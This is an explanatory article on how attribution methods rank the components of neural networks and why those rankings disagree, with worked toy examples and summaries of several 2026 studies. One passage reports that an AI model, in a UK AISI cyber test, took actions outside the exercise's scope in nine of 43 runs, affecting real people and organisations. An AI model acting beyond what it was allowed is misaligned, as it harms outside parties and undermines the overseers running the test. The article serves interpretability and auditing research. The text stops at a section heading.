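# When component importance rankings disagree across attribution methods

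## What is a component importance ranking, and who relies on one?

A component importance ranking lists the parts of a neural network in order of how much each matters for one behaviour on one set of prompts. In a language model, these components are usually attention heads, MLP blocks or single neurons. Such rankings come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

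To rank components, researchers can score each one by switching it off and seeing how the output changes, by copying in its activity from a run on a different prompt, or by estimating such effects from gradients, which takes much less compute. These methods often rank the same components in different orders. That is acceptable for someone who only wants a place to start looking, but it is a bigger problem for an auditor who has named the top components in one ranking as the cause of a fault, because another method might have ranked other components highest.

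### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes everything that follows as repeated addition to that vector. Each layer of the model has an attention block and then a feed-forward block, often called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, and the running total is called the residual stream.

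An attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what the residual stream holds at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP block handles one position at a time. Its neurons are the individual numbers its non-linear function produces, and each neuron has a fixed output vector. The block multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation (the neuron's value on the current input) and sums the results.

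After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get the logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Since all the components only ever added to the stream, the logits split into one term per component:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} m\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, $h$ and $m$ are the outputs of the heads and MLP blocks, and $W_U$ is the final matrix. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that many models apply just before $W_U$.)

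A component's term in this sum measures only its direct effect on the logits. Each component also adds to the stream that every later component takes in, so it can affect the logits indirectly. A head in layer 2 may contribute almost nothing through its own term and still matter a great deal because heads in layer 9 depend on what it wrote. Anyone defining an importance score therefore has to choose which of these effects to count.

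### The IOI task in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is a common test case. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 heads to rank. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it with IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI partly because the right answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and partly because new findings can be compared with earlier work on the circuit.

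Measuring how much a component matters requires a measure of how well the model performs. Wang and colleagues mainly used the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On a prompt with exactly that difference, the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

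The logit difference is one of several output measures, and the others can give different results for the same model. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability it gave the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts. Part of that gap may arise because a logit difference compares only two names, so a third word can outscore both.

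Most of the methods also need a pair of prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that closely matches it but has a different right answer. For instance, the corrupted prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to", where the answer is now "John". A component that only detects that the text is English, or that a name should come next, does much the same thing on both prompts, so the two runs differ mostly in the part of the computation that picks the name. Wang and colleagues corrupted their prompts more thoroughly by putting in three unrelated names, so that no single name was the right answer.

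In one experiment, they scored each head by replacing what it sent directly to the logits with what it would have sent on the corrupted prompt, then recording the change in logit difference. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing the output of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) made the logit difference fall sharply. Replacing the output of heads 10.7 and 11.10 made it rise, which means these two heads normally push against the right answer.

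### From scores to a claim

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines component attribution as a function that scores each component for a particular model output. Researchers typically average these scores over many prompts and sort the components by their averages.

A ranking also depends on whether components are sorted by signed score or absolute size. Among the IOI heads, 10.7 and 11.10 rank at the bottom by signed score, below heads that do nothing, but near the top by absolute size. Wang and colleagues counted them as part of the mechanism and named them Negative Name Mover Heads.

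A ranking on its own shows only that one head scored higher than another. People make a stronger claim when they apply a cut-off, for example by taking the top ten heads and writing that "these ten heads do it". After disabling the main heads that copy the name to the output, Wang and colleagues scored the rest again and called the eight with the highest direct influence Backup Name Mover Heads, although the ninth head also had a score. Only four of the eight closely resembled the regular Name Movers, while two copied both names and two appeared to copy the wrong one.

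This kind of work often produces a circuit, a subset of components (or of connections between them) that researchers propose as responsible for the behaviour. The IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues found them by working backwards from the logits, scoring heads at each stage by their effect on the heads already found, rather than by taking the top 26 from one list. They then ablated all heads outside the circuit, replacing their activations with averages, and the logit difference dropped by 0.46. The circuit thus kept 87% of the full model's performance, a measure called faithfulness. They left every MLP block intact throughout, so the result concerns which heads matter under that condition.

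The 26 heads in this circuit make up 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues give the figure as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Suppose that two methods score five imaginary heads like this:

| Head | Score, method 1 | Score, method 2 | Rank, method 1 | Rank, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
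| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Do the methods agree? The usual measures give very different answers.

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the scores themselves fit a straight line, from 1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 to −1 (a perfect falling line). Here it is 0.8, almost entirely because both methods score head A far above the rest.

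**Spearman correlation** is Pearson correlation computed on the ranks. When there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a component's two ranks and $n$ is the number of components. The squared differences in the table add up to 20, so the correlation is exactly 0.

**Kendall's tau** takes the number of component pairs that both methods put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five heads make ten pairs. The methods agree on the four that include A and disagree on the other six, so tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

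**Top-k overlap** is the share of the top $k$ heads that the two lists have in common. The top two are A and B under method 1, and A and E under method 2, so the lists share one head of two and the overlap is 0.5.

The **Jaccard index** divides the number of components in both sets by the number in at least one of them. For those same top twos, it is one head out of three, or 0.33. Unlike top-k overlap, it also works for circuits of different sizes. For two lists of equal length, it is lower than the overlap unless the lists contain the same components or share none. For example, two top tens with eight heads in common have an overlap of 0.8 and a Jaccard index of 0.67.

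The gap between these measures grows with the number of components. If two methods rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and agree on the top ten, including their order, but their rankings of the other 134 are unrelated, the expected Spearman correlation is only 0.19 and the expected Kendall's tau is about 0.13. If one method reverses the other's ranking of those 134 heads, Spearman falls to −0.61. In both cases, the methods still agree on which ten heads matter most. The low correlations come entirely from the other heads, whose scores may all be close to zero, where the order is mostly noise.

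The Spearman correlation can also be high when two methods disagree completely about the top heads, which is worse for an audit. Suppose the second method swaps the first method's top ten heads with those in places 11 to 20, keeping the order within each group, and leaves the remaining 124 heads where they were. The two top tens then have no head in common, but the Spearman correlation is 0.996.

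Real comparisons show a milder form of this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared two fast attribution methods by the Spearman correlation of their scores and the Jaccard index of the circuits they yield, and found that agreement in scores did not carry over to the circuits. A high rank correlation is therefore weak support for a claim about a particular set of heads. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, averages the Spearman correlation over all pairs of methods and treats a high average as a sign that conclusions are robust to the choice of method. That is reasonable for conclusions about the whole ordering, but a conclusion about the top few components needs a measure of how much the methods' top few overlap.

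Overlap needs a baseline, though, because two lists will share some components by chance. Two random top tens out of 144 heads share only 0.7 heads on average, but two random top seventies share about 34. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares each Jaccard index, at a fixed cut-off of 200, with the 99th percentile of what random permutation produces. In one model, a search method that prunes connections step by step agreed with two gradient methods on components at 0.28 to 0.31, which was 2.2 to 3.0 times that baseline.

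### Who uses the rankings

Researchers who look for circuits rely on component importance rankings the most. Zhang and colleagues name model editing, steering and regulation as other applications of attribution methods.

Model editing is the most direct use of a component importance ranking. Someone who wants to remove a false fact from a model has to choose which weights to change, and a ranking supplies the candidates. Changing only the top-ranked neuron will seldom be enough. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched neurons off and found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

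A developer who wants to monitor a model's internal activity also has to decide which parts to watch. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring and auditing for potentially unsafe cognition among the field's applications, along with better control of what models do, and treats these as unsolved problems. For regulation, a developer could include a ranking in the documentation explaining how a system reaches its outputs.

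Investigations into why a model went wrong can also rely on these rankings. *Judge Circuits*, a small-scale example, uses scored components and connections to explain why language models that grade text give inconsistent verdicts when the format changes.

The large AI companies also run investigations, though not necessarily in the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components and towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey sees a growing need for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis. One of Lindsey's examples is a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took actions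 outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the transcripts of those nine runs.

According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the context drove its decisions. A ranking of heads or neurons does not directly show either, and Lindsey does not present one as the basis of this work. Investigators could still use a ranking as one piece of evidence, for example by switching off the highest-scoring heads to test a suspected cause. Their finding would then depend in part on which method produced the scores.

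## What does each method measure?

Most importance scores compare an ordinary run of a model with a run in which a researcher has changed a single component. The methods differ in what the researcher puts into that component and what the rest of the model is computing at the time. Some methods save computation by estimating the result of the second run instead of performing it.

Let $M(x)$ be the output measure on the clean input $x$, $M(x')$ the same measure on the corrupted input $x'$, and $z_i(x)$ the activation of component $i$ on input $x$. Then $M(x;\, i \leftarrow v)$ is the output measure when the model runs on $x$ with component $i$'s activation set to $v$. Every later component recomputes from its new inputs, so the change in $M$ includes indirect effects as well as the direct one.

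The formulas below give a positive score to a component that supports the clean answer. Published formulas use different sign conventions. For example, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) subtracts in the opposite order and then takes the absolute value.

### Ablation

Zero ablation is the simplest intervention:

$$M(x) - M(x;\, i \leftarrow 0)$$

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero and scores the component by the resulting drop in the output measure. It needs no second prompt, which is convenient for behaviours that have no obvious corrupted version. However, the component's output may never be zero in normal use. Suppose a head adds much the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Later layers will have adapted to that vector in training, so zeroing the head can disrupt their computation even if the head carries no information about the prompt.

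Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation $\bar z_i$ over some reference set of prompts:

$$M(x) - M(x;\, i \leftarrow \bar z_i)$$

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set. It measures how much the output depends on the difference between the activation on a given prompt and that average, so the score depends on the reference set. An average over indirect object identification (IOI) prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as a signal that a name comes next. An average over ordinary web text loses most of that shared information too, so the same head can get a higher score.

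Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt $X$, drawn at random from the dataset, and averages over draws:

$$M(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[M(x;\, i \leftarrow z_i(X))\big]$$

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the main argument for replacing a component's activation with its value on a random prompt. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that nothing in its activation about this particular input matters for the task, rather than that the model would work with any number in its place. A value from a random prompt tests that claim fairly directly because the component really produces that value, but for a different input. An average may be a value that never occurs.

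Ablations that replace a layer's activations with those from other prompts are noisy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts in a 7-billion-parameter language model. On average, the ablations removed the layer's direct contribution as intended, but the effect varied substantially between replacements.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call zero, mean and resample ablation "total" ablations, because the replacement carries no information about the current input. They point out that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes what the component had computed about the input, and it may also "spoof" later components, which then receive a value that indicates a different input or clashes with everything else they receive. Only the deletion is evidence that the component mattered. Their own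 method, optimal ablation, therefore uses whichever constant does the least damage:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\text{output}(X;\, i \leftarrow v),\ \text{output}(X)\big)\big]$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original's. No total ablation can have a lower expected loss. The proof is short: the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. Whatever loss another total ablation causes beyond this minimum comes from spoofing, Li and Janson conclude. There is no formula for the best constant, so they search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

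### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching takes the replacement from a matched prompt, and it can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run:

$$\text{noising: } M(x) - M(x;\, i \leftarrow z_i(x'))$$

$$\text{denoising: } M(x';\, i \leftarrow z_i(x)) - M(x')$$

Noising measures whether a component's clean activation is necessary for the model to keep its answer, while denoising measures whether that activation alone is sufficient to restore the answer. A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. The two methods differ because every other component starts from clean values in noising and from corrupted values in denoising.

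A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero in both directions, however much the model relies on it. The scores therefore depend heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this choice largely defines the task. They note that if the corrupted IOI prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one rather than simply producing the right name.

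Papers use the same terms for different methods. Mueller and colleagues use "activation patching" broadly, to include zero and mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for replacing an activation with one from the paired corrupted prompt, which is noising, whereas Li and Janson reserve the term for replacing it with one from an independently drawn prompt. "Resample ablation" scores for the same head can therefore come from different experiments in different papers.

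Averaging over prompts also requires choosing whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but in their fast estimates they average the absolute values. A head that raises $M$ by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half scores 0 under the definition, but would score 1 under the averaging rule they use for the estimates.

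### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution replaces nothing. It picks out the component's own term in the sum that makes up the logits. For a logit difference, the score is

$$\Big(\frac{z_i(x)}{\sigma} \odot \gamma\Big) \cdot \big(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream, and each $w$ is the column of the final matrix $W_U$ for one token. The normalisation step just before that matrix uses $\sigma$, which measures the spread or size of the whole residual stream, and $\gamma$, a learned scale. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. Because $\sigma$ depends on every component at once, the contributions add up only if the researcher holds it at its value from the original run. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this, as do McGrath and colleagues.

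Unlike ablation, direct logit attribution leaves out a component's effects through later components. It can also give a component too much credit. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studies a four-layer model in which later components erase what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The earlier component still gets full credit for its output, although the final residual stream no longer contains it.

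### Gradients, and estimates built on them

The gradient of $M$ with respect to an activation is a slope, the rate at which $M$ changes as the activation changes by a tiny amount:

$$\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial z_i}$$

A backward pass, which is also used in training, computes this slope, or gradient, for every activation at once. Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as measures of sensitivity to small changes. A head's activation has many numbers, so its gradient is a vector that the researcher must reduce to a single score, for instance by taking its length. The plain gradient doesn't measure how far the activation moves between prompts, so a component can have a steep slope even if its activation hardly ever changes.

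Attribution patching puts that distance back in. It multiplies the slope by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

$$\big(z_i(x) - z_i(x')\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}$$

If $M$ were a linear function of the activation, this estimate would equal the effect of an actual patch. $M$ usually isn't linear, so the result depends on where the researcher takes the slope. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, takes it on the corrupted run, which estimates denoising. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean run, which estimates noising. Both call the method attribution patching. Nanda presents it as a way to generate hypotheses and uses exact patches to check the best candidates.

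Circuit researchers often score connections instead of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced the name edge attribution patching (EAP) for a procedure that scores every connection in this way and keeps those with the highest absolute scores. The score for the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ uses the slope at $v$'s input, so it covers only the effect that goes through $v$. The same paper warns that the method fails with KL divergence, a measure of how far the changed model's output probabilities are from the original ones. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the model is unchanged, so its slope there is zero and every score is zero too.

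Integrated gradients take the slope at many points between the two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed the method to attribute a network's prediction to its input features, such as the pixels of an image. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted it to circuits as EAP-IG. With $e$ and $e'$ for the vectors that represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $n$ steps, the version for components is

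$$\big(z_i(x) - z_i(x')\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial M\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{n}(e - e')\big)}{\partial z_i}$$

The model runs on a series of blends of the two prompts, and the score uses the average slope across them. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. Because most of the blends differ from the clean prompt, the method also works with KL divergence.

Integrated gradients and patching measure different things. In the original setting, with enough steps, integrated gradients scores add up exactly to the difference in output between the two inputs, a property called completeness. Each score is a share of that total and depends on how everything else changes along the path between the inputs. Inside a transformer, an early head may act through a later one, so adding their scores would count that effect twice.

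Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the slope with a coefficient $\rho_i$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's predictions:

$$\big(z_i(x) - z_i(x')\big)^{\top} \rho_i$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) computes $\rho_i$ with a backward pass whose rules are altered to estimate activation patching more closely. The pass treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, although both depend on the input. Where two signals are multiplied, it halves the credit to avoid counting it twice. At a non-linear function $f(u)$, it uses the ratio $f(u)/u$ instead of the slope. Where $f$ is flat, the slope is zero but the ratio may not be, so components that feed into that stretch can still get a score. *RelP* applies these rules on the run that receives the patch. In *How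 Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that is the corrupted run, so that paper's RelP scores are in the denoising direction.

### What the scores cost

These are the runs needed to score all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on one prompt or pair of prompts:

| Method | Passes through the model |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 145 forward |
| Mean ablation | 145 forward, plus one for each prompt in the average |
| Resample ablation, 15 draws | 2,176 forward |
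| Noising or denoising | 146 forward |
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward |
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward |

For a model this small, anyone can run the exact methods. With larger models and finer components, they become much slower than the gradient methods, because the number of interventions grows with the number of components while the gradient methods need the same few passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes and estimates that attribution patching is 30,000 times faster at scoring every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues report that DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per position.

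### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a complete hypothesis about how a model produces a behaviour. It replaces activations with those from other randomly chosen inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. If the behaviour persists, that supports the hypothesis as a whole, but the test does not score individual components.

### One toy model, thirteen sets of scores

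An invented model with four components, A, B, C and D, is small enough to work through by hand. Their activations are the single numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the output measure is

$$M = 3\cdot\min(a+b,\,1) + c + d$$

The function $\min(a+b, 1)$ is the smaller of $a+b$ and 1. On the clean input, $a = b = d = 1$ and $c = 2$, so $M = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6$. On the corrupted input, $a = b = d = 0$ and $c$ is still 2, so $M = 2$.

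| Method | A | B | C | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | C |
| Mean ablation, over both inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | D |
| Resample ablation, over both inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | D |
| Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |
| Denoising | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| Direct logit attribution, clean input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | C |
| Plain gradient, clean input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | C and D |
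| Plain gradient, corrupted input | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| Attribution patching, clean slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |
| Attribution patching, corrupted slope | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| Integrated gradients, joint path | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| RelP, clean input | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| RelP, corrupted input | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | A and B |

D is the simplest case because it adds its activation directly to the output. That activation is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so removing or patching D changes $M$ by 1. The slope is 1 everywhere, so all the gradient methods also give 1. The mean activation over the two inputs is 0.5, so mean ablation changes $M$ by only 0.5. Resample ablation draws the clean value half the time, which leaves $M$ unchanged, and the corrupted value half the time, which lowers $M$ by 1, so the average change is also 0.5.

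C adds 2 to the output whatever the input. Zero ablation removes this contribution and direct logit attribution counts it in full, so both give C a score of 2. Mean ablation, resample ablation and both kinds of patch replace 2 with 2, so they give a score of 0. The plain gradient is 1, because $M$ rises by the same amount as $c$. The remaining methods multiply by the difference between the two activations, which is zero, so they also give a score of 0. In Li and Janson's terms, all of zero ablation's score for C is spoofing, because replacing its output with the constant 2 would have done no damage. Real models have constants like this. Nanda notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the total logit difference, regardless of which name is right.

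A and B can each do the same job. Their sum is 2 on the clean input, but the min function caps it at 1. Zero ablating or noising either component leaves a sum of 1, mean ablation leaves 1.5, and resampling leaves either 1 or 2. None of these sums is below the cap, so all four methods give a score of 0. On the corrupted input the sum is 0, and restoring either component raises it to 1 and $M$ by 3. The slope is 0 when the sum is 2, and 3 when the sum is 0. Direct logit attribution gives A and B a score of 0 on both inputs if a later component takes in their outputs and computes the min, because the 3 is then attributed to that component.

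For integrated gradients, suppose all four activations move in a straight line from their corrupted values to their clean ones. A and B rise together, so their sum reaches the limit of 1 halfway along. The slope is 3 up to that point and 0 after it, an average of 1.5. The four scores add up to 4, which equals the change in $M$ from 2 to 6. The noising scores add up to 1 and the denoising scores to 7.

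With only five steps, the result is rougher. The formula from Hanna and colleagues takes slopes at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way. Two of these are on the steep part, so A and B get 1.2 each. The formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes slopes from the corrupted input (0%) to 80%. Three of these are on the steep part, so A and B get 1.8 each. With a single step, the scores can be at either extreme. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the EAP-IG version in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark takes its slope at the corrupted input when it uses one step. Here that would give A and B 3 each, the same as denoising.

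RelP gets its 1.5 differently, from the ratio of the min function's output to its input. On the clean input, the function turns 2 into 1, so the ratio is one half, and half of 3 is 1.5. On the corrupted input, both numbers are 0 and the ratio is undefined, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the ordinary slope instead, which gives 3. The clean score also depends on how the function is written. The expression $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-u)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged, equals $\min(u, 1)$ for every $u$. But on the clean input, ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the ratio is 0 and the scores for A and B drop from 1.5 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object to layer-wise relevance propagation because two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

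So the methods can rank C, D, or A and B together first, and every entry in the table is correct by its method's definition. D matters to an engineer who wants to know which single component would break the clean answer if it took its corrupted value. An engineer who wants to repair the corrupted answer with a single patch can start with either A or B. C matters to someone who wants to know what makes up the 6.

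Attribution methods can disagree even when their scores must add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients assign the whole rise to $x_1$, the smaller input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, changes the variables from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, averages each variable's effect over every possible order, and gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

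### Four reasons for disagreement

Two methods may rank the same components differently because they are meant to measure different quantities. The intervention, the inputs and the output measure determine that quantity, so changing any of them changes the correct answer. This is why zero ablation, noising and denoising give different rankings for the toy model. Changing the corrupted prompt can also change the ranking. If $c$ were 0 on the corrupted input instead of 2, noising would give C a score of 2, and C would move from joint last to first. More prompts or more compute will not make such rankings agree, because each is already correct for the quantity it measures.

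Rankings can also disagree because one method approximates the other badly. If the toy model's clean value of $b$ is 0.5 instead of 1, the clean sum of A and B is 1.5, which is still on the flat part, so attribution patching with the clean slope gives A a score of 0 and ranks D first. An exact noising patch of A lowers the sum to 0.5 and reduces $M$ by 1.5, which ranks A first, ahead of D with 1. The attribution patching score for A is a mistake because it was supposed to match the result of that patch. Running exact patches on only the highest-scoring components would not catch the mistake, since A is at the bottom of the list. A difference between the same estimate and denoising would not be evidence of a mistake, because the clean slope does not estimate the effect of denoising.

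Sampling noise can reorder components even when the target and the method stay the same. In the toy model, each resampled value for D gives a score of either 0 or 1. With 15 draws, the average typically misses the true score of 0.5 by about 0.13. A second component with a true score of 0.6 and similar noise would rank below D roughly three times in ten. The choice of prompts in a dataset adds the same kind of noise. The noise shrinks as the sample grows, but halving the error takes four times as many draws.

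Finally, several answers may fit equally well. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of components that keeps $M$ at 6 when all the others take their corrupted values. A and D do this, since $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$, and so do B and D. Two searches could return different sets without either being wrong, and running them on more data would not resolve the difference. A researcher who reports only A and D leaves out B, although B could replace A without changing the output.

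## How much do the rankings disagree in practice?

Six papers from 2026 scored the same components with two methods and reported how well the results matched. Three checked a gradient estimate against the exact patches it replaces. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) did this for a language model that completes abstract patterns. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) used two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model that chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

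*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) each compared two gradient-based methods. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared direct attribution with noising in reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a language model to write better ones.

| Study | Model and components | Behaviour and sample | Methods | Agreement |
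|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinier and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, 5,120 heads | Completing abstract patterns | Attribution patching, exact patching | Pearson 0.983, Spearman 0.60, top-20 overlap 0.95 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | GR00T N1.7, attention output of some layers | Robot instructions, 10,000 recorded steps | Attribution patching, exact patching | Spearman 0.972 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | π0.5, attention output of some layers | Same | Same | Spearman 0.097 |
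| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, attention and MLP blocks | Reward now or later, 71 prompt pairs | EAP-IG, exact patching | Same leading layers |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Five models, 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks each | Six tasks, 1,000 prompts each | EAP-IG, RelP | Mean Spearman 0.36, Jaccard 0.23 |
| Batra and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE, heads | Three spatial relations in images | Attribution patching with clean slope, with corrupted slope | 2, 2 and 1 of the top three heads shared |
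| Nadaf | Two reward models, 64 blocks each | Three qualities of a reply, one pair of replies each | Direct attribution, noising | Spearman −0.445 to +0.125 |

### Gradient estimates against exact patches

Attribution patching ought to agree with activation patching, since it estimates the same effect. In Llama-3.1-70B, whether it does depends on the measure.

Pinier and colleagues wanted to know whether the attention heads that most resemble human brain recordings are also the ones the model relies on, so they needed an importance score for every head. The model saw three solved examples and then a sequence such as AAABAAA, which it should continue with B. To compute the exact score, they took a head's average output on clean prompts, patched it into corrupted prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

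The estimated and exact scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. Their top 20s shared 19 heads, while two random sets of 20 from the 5,120 heads would share 0.08 on average. The overlap was 90% for the top 50 and 91% for the top 150. The estimate could therefore identify the leading heads with little loss, and Pinier and colleagues used it to select heads. They warned, however, that the complete rankings are not interchangeable. The low Spearman correlation probably comes from the thousands of heads with effects close to zero.

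They then used the estimate in 16 other models without showing that it matches exact patching there. They did test the rankings by zeroing heads from the top of the list down. Over the first 30% of heads, this lowered accuracy in all 17 models more than zeroing random heads did. The high-ranked heads therefore mattered as a group, but the test can't show that exact patching would have picked the same ones.

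Results from robot models show why that gap matters. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted written instructions in several ways, such as swapping a word for a synonym, reversing "left" and "right", naming an object that was not in the scene or deleting the instruction altogether. In the part of the model that generates movements, they patched the output of the attention block one layer at a time and measured the error in the predicted movement. In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching matched the exact effects almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the same procedure gave a correlation of 0.097, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.448).

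Reversed directions caused some of the disagreement in π0.5. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, while exact patching found clearly negative effects. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation only to 0.251 and barely changed the Pearson correlation (from 0.089 to 0.097).

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear approximation gets worse further from the output because more non-linear steps lie in between. That fits the large errors they found in the first layers, but it fits less well with their results for the other kinds of corruption, where the estimate was reasonable in early layers and fell further short in later ones. Each of their correlations also pools different layers and kinds of corruption, so 0.972 does not exactly measure how well two rankings of layers agree for a single behaviour.

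### An agreement by layer

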